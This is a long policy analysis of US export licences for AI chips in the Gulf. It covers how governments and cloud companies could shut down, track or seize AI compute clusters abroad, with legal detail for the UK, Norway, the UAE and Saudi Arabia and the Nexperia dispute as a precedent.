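Park told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi licence "may be ephemeral" and that Washington can revoke it for a specific product or user. BIS regulations support this. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already on its way. The regulations contain no explicit requirement that a buyer return chips already installed when a licence is revoked. Licences normally last four years, and BIS expects a new application when a company named on one changes ownership.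 Humain might therefore have to reapply if outside investors bought into the company itself rather than into a particular data centre.

Washington's strongest leverage over Humain comes from the chips Humain has not yet received. The 35,000 chips approved so far would use roughly 1 per cent of the 6 gigawatts that Humain plans. Filling the rest would take about a hundred more approvals of that size, any of which BIS could refuse. This leverage weakens as Humain installs more chips, and it would weaken much faster if Saudi Arabia obtained the UAE's status. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if Washington considers similar treatment for other Gulf partners.

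Park points to defence ties to explain why the UAE got better terms. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2024, a status it shares only with India. She also mentions the presence of the BIS officer and, more tentatively, the UAE's earlier start. The war with Iran probably mattered more. According to Hindustan Times, Emirati forces flew dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and an American official said this showed the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally. Emirati officials had gone directly to the White House after the war began to ask for the change, citing the trade benefits India received after becoming a Major Defense Partner.

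### The dispute in Washington

Critics have raised three main objections to the sales, some of which have been answered better than others. One is about location. Some in Washington question whether so much computing power should be built outside the United States at all, and others doubt that the Gulf can protect it. Michael Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but that this did not show it could keep a data centre secure.

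In response, the Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitment to preventing "the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". Its Bureau of Industry and Security added in the Federal Register that the new access would not compromise the expansion of American digital infrastructure. The companies can cite their binding assurances and the security conditions they have met. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf was deliberately making itself part of America's computing network to serve regions that data centres in the United States cannot easily reach.

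If the UAE makes the matching investments, they are the best answer to the worry that computing capacity is leaving the US. They would not change who controls the capacity in Abu Dhabi, where an Emirati utility could still cut the power even if the UAE funded another gigawatt in Texas. Sobolik's doubt is harder to answer in public because the security terms that would resolve it are secret.

The objection about China applies to both countries. Park notes that G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, but that Washington has not given Emirati entities blanket approval and that the state investors ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. The July rule deals with part of this problem by leaving state-owned companies off the list. But MGX, which Mubadala helped to set up, can expect a favourable review, and what BIS would require of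 it is not public. The UAE's defenders can say that BIS has an officer in the country and can take a company off the list. Removal would stop new deliveries but would not recover chips already delivered.

The most heated argument is over Sheikh Tahnoon's investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, which critics connect to the chip approvals. In financial disclosures released in June 2026, the president reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the stake, according to Hindustan Times. At a House hearing in July, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won control of Congress in the November midterm elections.

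The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said at the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives, and called the rule "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". Ambassador Al Otaiba said the rule "advances decades of deep and dependable" cooperation between the two countries.

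No public evidence shows that the investment bought the approvals. The UAE began asking for more chips under President Biden, and its part in the war gave Washington another reason to reward it. However, Kessler's denial covers only his own conversations, and Emirati officials had made their request directly to the White House. An investigation with access to White House records could reveal more than his testimony did about whether the investment influenced the approvals.

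Soliman doubts that even a Democratic House would fully reverse American policy, because US cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. The White House may be less predictable. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a 27 November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, mentions the president's recent comments about possibly restricting how US companies operate data centres abroad. It was unclear whether the comments would become policy. If they did, the restrictions would apply to eight of the ten companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a licence, because those eight are American.

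## Can a US company or the US government shut down a cluster abroad remotely?

A US cloud company that runs a cluster abroad can shut it down within minutes, as long as the network link is open. The US government cannot do this itself and would have to order a company to act. That is harder at a site like Narvik, because Nscale, which owns the machines, is an English company. Nvidia says its chips contain no hidden off switch, and no public evidence contradicts this. Other measures, such as refusing spare parts, would probably leave most of a cluster working for years.

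| Measure | Who holds it | Time to take effect | What it stops | What could still run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts and keys | Whoever runs the control plane | Minutes to hours | One customer's work, or everyone's | Other software, if someone on site can install it |
| Deleting or withholding model weights | The lab | Minutes to hours | That lab's models | Any other model, and any copy already made |
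| Ending software licences and updates | Nvidia and other software suppliers | Months or longer | Security fixes, support and some paid features | Most software already installed |
| Refusing repairs and spare parts | Nvidia, server makers and the cloud company | Years | Replacement of broken parts | Every machine that still works |

### Revoking accounts and keys

Customers reach a cloud company's machines through accounts, which the control plane checks. The company can revoke an account to keep a customer from starting new work, and it can also halt work already running. If it holds the encryption keys for the customer's stored files, it can withhold them, leaving the files on the disks but unreadable.

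In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence, after the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure in Europe. But a customer with some warning can move its files before the company acts. The unit had reportedly moved the data out of a Dutch data centre weeks before the cutoff, soon after the Guardian's first story.

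A remote command also has to reach the site. Cloud companies design their systems to keep running work in progress when the control plane fails, which AWS calls "static stability", because each outage would otherwise interrupt customers' work. A broken link therefore does not necessarily stop a cluster, and may prevent its operator from stopping it remotely. A company could build machines that shut down when they lose contact with headquarters, but few customers would accept that.

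What happens after a lockout depends on who administers the hardware. The large US cloud companies design many of their own servers and fit them with security chips, such as Google's Titan, that check the start-up software. A host that took over these servers might be unable to run any software the company had not approved. Neoclouds more often buy standard systems from server makers, and neocloud staff can normally erase these and install new software. No public test shows how long either kind of cluster would take to restart under a new operator.

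Microsoft could lock every customer out of the clusters it owns in the UAE, leaving the machines idle. It could also withdraw Azure and its customers' accounts at Narvik, but Nscale very likely owns the chips there. Once the contract allowed it, Nscale could install its own software and rent the same machines to someone else.

If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI or Oracle runs them, the cluster would fall between these cases. The American operator could lock everyone out at first, but G42 would still have the machines and, through Core42, some people who know how to run a cluster. G42 might need months to replace the operator's software.

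### Deleting or withholding the weights

The lab can delete its weights from a foreign site or, if it stores them encrypted, withhold the key. Recent Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted even while it runs, so that the operator cannot read it. The lab then releases the key only after verifying that the chip is genuine and running approved software. Encryption protects the weights better than deletion does, because a copy that someone had already taken would be useless without the key.

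Deleting a model's weights does not remove existing unencrypted copies, and whoever holds the machines could keep running one. Without a copy, they could still run any model whose weights are public, or train their own.

### Ending software licences and updates

Nvidia's basic driver, which lets a server use the chips, and CUDA, its set of programming tools, are free to download and work without contacting Nvidia. Much of the other software for training models is open source. Some paid products check for a licence. For example, Nvidia's software for dividing a chip among several virtual machines slows down without one. Large training runs use whole chips, so they do not normally need that software.

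If Nvidia stopped supplying updates, a cluster could still train the same models with the software it already had. The operator would gradually run into more trouble, because nobody would fix newly discovered security holes in Nvidia's code, and newer programs would eventually require a driver the cluster didn't have. Skilled staff could delay this by keeping to older versions.

Nvidia could in principle write an update that limits what its chips can do. However, the operator decides whether to install it, and an operator that expected a cut-off would have good reason to delay installing it.

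### Refusing repairs and spare parts

Large clusters break down constantly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day period of training on 16,384 H100 chips, in which unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. As a yearly rate per chip, these two categories come to:

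(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.091

That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. A restart can clear some faults, and technicians can fix others by reconnecting or replacing a part, so not every fault means a lost chip. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. Its software handled the other interruptions automatically, and the cluster was doing useful training more than 90 per cent of the time. The paper gives no count of the chips Meta had to scrap.

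The table below roughly estimates how much of a cluster would keep working without spare parts from outside. The second row treats every fault as a lost chip. The third is more pessimistic and assumes that one dead chip puts a whole removable tray out of use, which in Nvidia's GB300 racks means four GPUs.

| Assumption | Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
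| One fault in three destroys a chip | 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| Every fault destroys a chip | 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| Every fault disables a tray of four | 32% | 68% | 32% | 15% |

The first two rows seem more realistic, because technicians can often work around a dead chip or combine the good parts of two broken trays. Even if every fault destroyed a chip, about 32,000 of the 52,000 GB300s in Microsoft's first order for Narvik would still work after five years, which would be a very large cluster.

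*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on 1,056 Nvidia chips in Delta, an American research supercomputer. Memory errors were about three times as frequent per H100 as per A100, an older chip, but the H100's other critical hardware was more reliable. The paper projects that a larger system would need about 5 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. That figure allows for machines that are temporarily out of service, so it doesn't measure how quickly chips fail permanently.

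Neither study covers the GB300, and both were of clusters with normal support. A constant failure rate is also only a rough guide, because new hardware often has more faults in its first months and old hardware wears out. Parts other than the chips might fail first. Network switches and cables caused 35 of Meta's interruptions, and a liquid-cooled site also needs working pumps. A host could buy many of these parts from companies outside the United States, but would have more trouble replacing Nvidia's own boards and switches.

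A well-staffed cluster could probably do useful work for three to five years without its vendors' support, though the number of working chips would gradually fall. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips about once a year, so the cluster would fall behind newer clusters before it wore out. Refusing to sell a host the next generation of chips would therefore hurt it sooner than refusing to repair the chips it already has.

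### What the chips can report

Nvidia offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which was optional when announced in December 2025. Each GPU system sends readings, including its power use and how busy its chips are, to an outside cloud service. Nvidia explained in May 2026 that a small program on the server collects the data, and a cryptographic check compares the system with Nvidia's reference records to detect tampering. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

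On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. Nscale would presumably have to comply. It is less clear whether G42 and Humain would, because the announcement does not define a neocloud. The rule would probably not cover a government ministry that bought chips for its own use.

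Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs so far, fewer than Nscale plans to install for Microsoft at Narvik and Sines. Nvidia has not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), one reseller nevertheless said his company would gladly install the tool if that helped his customers get approval for chips. As with the November export rule, Nvidia's influence comes mainly from customers wanting to buy more chips.

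Nvidia's software can monitor a cluster but cannot shut it down. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia could not use it to switch off chips that turned up in China. In a slowdown, its readings could still help show whether machines that should be idle were busy. But Nvidia has described the readings as a service to the customer and has not promised to share them with a lab that has left the site.

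### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, lists several acceptable methods, including inspections, signals from the chips, and certificates from a US company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. Under that draft, Microsoft might only have to certify that its chips in Abu Dhabi were still there, while Nscale would need one of the other methods.

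The signal method measures how long a message takes to travel between a chip and several reference servers around the world, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, the message has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Several servers can therefore confirm, for example, that a chip is in Norway and not in China.

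Developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The demonstrations make his account more plausible, although a test on a few chips does not show that the method would work on millions.

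Compulsory location checking could also give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. That risk would depend on the method of checking. An inspector with a list of serial numbers, for example, would not create it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The chip bill was still not law on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress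 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

Even if the bill passes, it will not let anyone shut down a cluster. Infobae points out that it would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. The bill would also not detect the changes of tenant that matter most in friendly countries. If a Paris lab took over the cluster in Narvik, every chip would still report the same location.

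### Chips that could refuse to work

Nvidia denies that its chips can be disabled remotely. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible backdoors, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers", because anyone who learned to operate it could disable the chips used in hospitals, air-traffic systems and elsewhere. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read messages and that researchers found had serious flaws.

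Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny having a kill switch, since foreign customers would avoid chips that Washington could turn off. Outsiders cannot inspect every circuit and line of code, so they cannot confirm the denial. But the company would take a great risk by hiding a switch in millions of chips, where someone might find it, and nobody has publicly shown that one exists.

Researchers have proposed open versions of such a control. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes a chip licensed for a fixed amount of computing. The chip would count its work and stop at the limit until its owner obtained a new licence. In a second design, chips would work together at full speed only within a small, fixed group, which would make them useful for many customers but poor at training large models.

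Under the first design, the licence issuer could stop the machines by declining to renew the licence, whereas a cloud company has to send an order. The host could not keep the machines running by cutting the network link. The design would also give the issuer a great deal of power, and a failure in the licensing system could cut off thousands of innocent users. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is partly valid here, even though the control would not be secret.

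Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and require each processor to check its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. The bill does not exist yet, so it is unclear whether it would cover American companies' clusters in allied countries. It would have little effect on chips already delivered unless their owners agreed to change them. As of early December 2026, no US law requires such a usage limit, and Nvidia has not said it will build one.

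### The prosecutor's email account

Many Europeans worry that US companies already have too much power to cut them off. Their most common example is the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the court's officials, including its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

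Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, since the court could keep its services while one man lost his account. Microsoft's statements don't make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

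The case suggests that a US order can cut one customer off from an American service at a cluster abroad without affecting other customers. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a customer owned the machines, because Microsoft controlled the system that ran Khan's email. If the US government sanctioned a lab that rented directly from Nscale, Microsoft would have nothing to disconnect, though Nscale might comply to protect its American business.

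The CLOUD Act of 2018, which often comes up in the same debate, covers access to data and does not authorise anyone to shut down a service. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control when they receive a valid US legal demand, even if the data is in another country. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. The Act might help US investigators learn from Microsoft's records who had been using a cluster in Norway, and it might also apply to Nscale because Nscale does business in the United States.

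### European clouds that could run alone

Microsoft and AWS have responded to these worries with "sovereign" clouds, which give European customers or staff more control. In January 2026 AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany. AWS describes it as physically and legally separate from the rest of its network, with a German parent company and staff who live in the EU. It says the cloud could keep running if cut off from the rest of the world, and that authorised EU staff have access to a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

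In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep the services running if it lost in court. Customers can also run Microsoft's Azure Local in their own buildings without a connection to the company. Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany, both European-owned, offer or are preparing national clouds based on Microsoft's technology.

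If these designs work, they weaken US control. At an ordinary Azure site, Washington can order Microsoft to cut off a customer, and an engineer in Seattle can do it. With the AWS sovereign cloud, Amazon would have to instruct the managers of its German company, who might refuse because European law forbade it. Since they would have the code and the local controls, they could potentially keep the customer's service running. As the company's owner, Amazon could replace them, but that would take longer than revoking an account and might end up in a German court. Bleu and Delos have no US owner to give the instruction.

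These clouds would still need security fixes and new chips from American companies, so they would eventually fall behind if they stayed isolated. Neither Microsoft nor AWS appears to have published results from a long test of European staff running a full cloud on their own. The Azure-based cloud that Core42 sells in Abu Dhabi is sovereign in a narrower sense. It gives the government control over where its data is stored, but there is no public evidence that it could run for long without Microsoft.

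Sovereign clouds have probably had little effect on the large AI clusters so far. They mainly serve governments and regulated businesses, and nothing public suggests that Microsoft's clusters at Narvik or Sines are built to run without Microsoft. But if European governments demanded the same protection for training clusters, US companies would find it hard to limit that protection to hostile orders. A site that could keep running after a US president tried to cut off a European court could also keep running after Washington ordered it to observe a slowdown.

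## Can a host government seize a cluster or direct its use?

Any host government could seize the buildings and machines of a cluster on its soil, but using them without the company that runs them would be much harder. British and Norwegian ministers would need legal grounds, would usually have to pay compensation, and could be challenged in court. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, companies close to the state already own or are building much of the capacity, so those governments may not need to seize anything. As of early December 2026, no host government appears to have seized a US-linked AI cluster. The closest recent precedent is the Dutch government's 2025 intervention at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker.

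### Five ways to intervene

A host government can nationalise a cluster, which means taking ownership permanently, or requisition the machines, which means using them during an emergency and then returning them. It can also leave the owner in place and give it orders, for example to keep serving hospitals. It can block a sale, forbid the owner to export the chips, or cut off the electricity.

| Act | Owner afterwards | US operator | What the host gains |
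|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The state | Leaves, unless the state hires it back | The machines, without the operator's software |
| Requisition | The same company | Probably loses control during the emergency | Temporary use, if the host can find people to run the machines |
| Order to the company | The same company | Stays and has to carry out the order | The work it asked for, if the operator cooperates |
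| Blocking a sale or removal | The same company | Stays | The machines remain in the country |
| Cutting power | The same company | Stays, with nothing to run | A halt to all work on the site |

A host government can get useful computing most quickly by ordering the company to provide it, because the people who know the software keep doing their jobs. But a US operator might also be under orders from the US government. If the British government ordered it to keep a customer connected and the US government ordered it to cut that customer off, it would have to break one country's law. The engineers needed to carry out the British order might also be in Seattle, where British police have no jurisdiction.

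### The United Kingdom

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* gives ministers broad powers over deals in which someone acquires control of certain companies or assets. Acquiring a right to use an asset can count as gaining control of it, so a new lease on a hall full of chips might qualify.

A minister can make a final order only if they are satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal creates a risk to national security, and reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can impose conditions on an acquisition, prohibit it or unwind it, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*. Ministers can generally act within six months of learning about a deal, but no later than five years after it took place. The Act gives the companies no right to compensation, but they have 28 days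 to ask for judicial review.

Ministers also used this Act against Nexperia. In November 2022 they ordered it to sell at least 86 per cent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, more than a year after it had taken full ownership. An American company, Vishay, later bought the factory for $177 million. Ministers could likewise use the Act to keep a new tenant they distrusted out of a British cluster. But they could not use it against a US owner merely for switching off its machines, because there would be no acquisition to examine.

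The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* goes further, but only in an emergency. It lets the government make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate to the emergency, and existing law must be inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones.

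The regulations must also be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property. A government that permanently took a cluster would normally have to pay an amount reasonably related to its value, whatever the 2004 Act allows. A court could strike the regulations down. No government has yet used these powers. A pause in AI training would not meet the threshold by itself, but ministers would have a better argument if the pause also disabled software that hospitals relied on.

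Parliament can also pass a new law in a single day, as it did on 12 April 2025 with the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act. Ministers feared that Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, would let the company's blast furnaces go cold. The Act let ministers order the company to keep the furnaces running, and let officials enter the plant and take over if it refused. Jingye kept its shares. Ministers could ask for a similar Act for data centres, so the limits in existing statutes offer less protection than they appear to. However, officials can keep a furnace going with the workers already at the plant, whereas a cloud company can lock local staff out of a cluster from abroad.

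Ministers would gain further powers under a bill that is nearly law. Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres a regulated essential service. Ministers could then direct a regulated company to take an action or refrain from one. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, they could do this only if an actual or threatened compromise of a network or information system created a risk to national security, and if the direction was necessary and proportionate.

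A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to 10 per cent of its turnover or £17 million, whichever was higher, plus up to £100,000 a day for as long as it continued to disobey. The government plans a presumption that only the regulated company's own turnover counts, which would protect an American parent from the largest penalties. Companies could seek judicial review.

Ministers designed the power for cyberattacks, and the government gives the example of a hostile state hiding in a company's network. A tenant that stops training a model has not compromised anything. But the bill also covers an "operational compromise", and ministers might argue that this includes a foreign order to cut off a British public service. A court would have to decide whether the term covers such an order.

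According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Holmes said that government amendments would add controls on high-risk suppliers to the bill and could force companies to get security clearance for technology contracts before signing them. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on dependence on foreign technology. The House of Lords was due to consider the bill again on 7 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, the power to give directions will need further regulations before it takes effect.

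British ministers may have more influence over clusters still waiting for a grid connection. According to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the government's Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October 2026, offers "strategic" data centres priority for grid connections if they meet five tests, one of which includes providing secure computing for the health service and other public bodies. Britain could therefore gain some say over what a new cluster does without compelling anyone.

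In the covenant, ministers also say they could help transfer existing contracts for grid connections before 2030 to strategic projects, which puts sites that don't qualify at risk of losing theirs. Another government document from the same day says only that they are considering this. Neither document explains whether the contract holder would have to consent or would be compensated. CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) notes that the government's new powers over grid connections last until December 2028. For clusters already running, the Energy Act 1976 lets ministers restrict electricity use when an emergency affects the supply.

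### Norway

Under section 2-5 of Norway's Security Act of 2018, the King in Council (in practice, the cabinet) can make any decision necessary to stop an activity that poses a "not insignificant" risk to national security interests, even if the activity is legal under other laws. In March 2021 the government used this power to stop Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, which made engines for the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company. Rolls-Royce later sold the business to a British buyer at a lower price.

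The government could probably use the same section to stop Nscale from selling the Narvik site, or anyone from shipping its chips abroad. Making Nscale run particular models would be harder, because the section is about preventing threats and the government would have to argue that leaving the machines idle was itself a threat. Nscale could challenge the decision in a Norwegian court, though courts tend to defer to ministers on security.

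Taking ownership would be more complicated. The Expropriation Act of 1959 covers land, buildings and rights over them, and the authorities must show that the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. The state could use the act to take the halls at Kvandal for a listed public purpose, but not the racks inside them. Norway would need its emergency laws or a new statute to take the racks. Section 105 of the constitution requires full compensation when the state takes any property for public use, movable or not, and a court can set the amount.

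A 1951 emergency law lets the armed forces requisition what they need, in return for payment, in wartime and comparable emergencies. A 1950 law lets the cabinet set aside ordinary statutes when the country is at war, when war threatens, or when its independence or security is in danger. A 2011 business preparedness law gives broadly similar powers for supply crises short of war. A Russian attack in the north, or the threat of one, might meet these tests, but a commercial dispute with Microsoft would not.

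The state also has influence over Narvik without these laws. It owns Statnett, which runs the national transmission grid, and the energy regulator can ration electricity in a severe shortage. The state's export credit agency is one of the project's lenders.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE's constitution protects private property on paper. Article 21 allows the state to take it only for the public benefit, under a law and with fair compensation, and Article 39 forbids general confiscation. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law has a similar protection, and the kingdom's 2025 investment law repeats it for foreign investors. An American company could take a dispute over a seizure to the local courts, but it would be unwise to count on an Emirati or Saudi judge to overrule the leadership on national security.

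These promises protect only property that the state doesn't already control. They would cover Microsoft's chips in the UAE, and Oracle's racks at Stargate UAE if Oracle owns them. They would not matter for machines owned by G42 or Humain, because Abu Dhabi and Riyadh could redirect those through internal company decisions.

Abu Dhabi could also act through G42's contracts with an American tenant. G42 could refuse to renew the lease, dispute a bill or stop repairing the cooling system until the tenant left, and the government could describe this as a commercial dispute. In an international claim, the tenant's lawyers would have to show that G42 had acted on the state's instructions or used government powers, and they might have no document that proved it.

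### The Nexperia case

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and the Chinese company Wingtech has indirectly owned it since 2019, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that no minister had used since it took effect in 1952. The law was originally meant for national emergencies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025).

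The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future as a European company, while ordinary production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The affected parties could object in court. In the terms used above, the state gave orders to the company and blocked removal without taking ownership.

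The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles disputes over how companies are run, went further after some of Nexperia's own directors asked it to intervene. It suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, gave a temporary director the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government says it had no part in this. The Netherlands wanted Nexperia exempted from the new US rule on companies half-owned by listed ones, and court papers showed that US officials had said Zhang would probably have to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption.

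China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan for packaging, so carmakers around the world soon ran short of chips. The Chinese operations also stopped taking instructions from the head office in Nijmegen. Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, the discs of silicon that chips are cut from, and of opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

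Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. He called the suspension a constructive step after talks with the Chinese authorities. Beijing eased its export controls, but Wingtech did not get its shares back. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber decided to keep its own measures in force while investigators examined the company, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

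The dispute has since moved to courts in both countries. Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China in May 2026 for about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries for three years. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeyed, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The chamber also barred Wingtech from Nexperia's daily operations, Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. Global Times reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

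The people the court put in charge of Nexperia are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, but they deny planning to divide the company. The dispute has also hurt Wingtech badly. Its sales in the first half of 2026 were more than 90 per cent lower than a year earlier, and its shares had fallen more than 70 per cent that year by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

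### How far a cluster resembles Nexperia

The Dutch government controlled the headquarters and the European factories but could not control the plant in Dongguan. A government that took over a US-run cluster would similarly have the building and the chips, but companies that answer to the US government would still hold the control plane, the software updates and the spare parts.

The timing would differ, though. Nexperia needed the Dongguan plant every week, so China's response hurt almost at once. A cluster would need its operator's software immediately, but once someone had installed other software, it could run for years without new parts. The host would therefore face the most danger in the first weeks or months. A government that had trained its own engineers and tested replacement software beforehand could avoid much of the disruption the Dutch faced.

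Nexperia's Chinese operations are also a precedent for a cluster breaking away from its owner. Local managers stopped obeying a foreign headquarters, and the local authorities did not force them to. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese business has been approving domestic wafer suppliers and making chips on larger wafers. It has therefore survived for more than a year without its legal owner. Staff at a cluster abroad might likewise obey the host government instead of their employer. But they would have more trouble replacing Nvidia's boards locally than Nexperia's managers had replacing wafers.

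The Nexperia dispute has left control of the company split. The Dutch trustee holds the shares, the Chinese managers hold the Chinese factories, and each side ignores rulings from the other country's courts. The American owner of a seized cluster could likewise win a judgment in a US court and still have no access to the data centre.

### What protects an American owner

Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, allows a government to expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. The United States insists that payment be "prompt, adequate and effective", though other states have disputed that standard. A company usually can't enforce these rules itself, so its own government has to take up the claim, normally after the company has tried the host's courts.

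When a government seizes a company's property, the right to bring an international claim belongs to the country where the company is incorporated, as the International Court of Justice held in the Barcelona Traction case in 1970. If Norway requisitioned Nscale's machines at Narvik, Britain would have the claim over the machines, and Microsoft would have lost only its contract for computing. A 1922 arbitration might help Microsoft. The US government had requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian customers in 1917. The tribunal ruled that the customers' contracts were property, and the United States had to pay Norway about $12 million.

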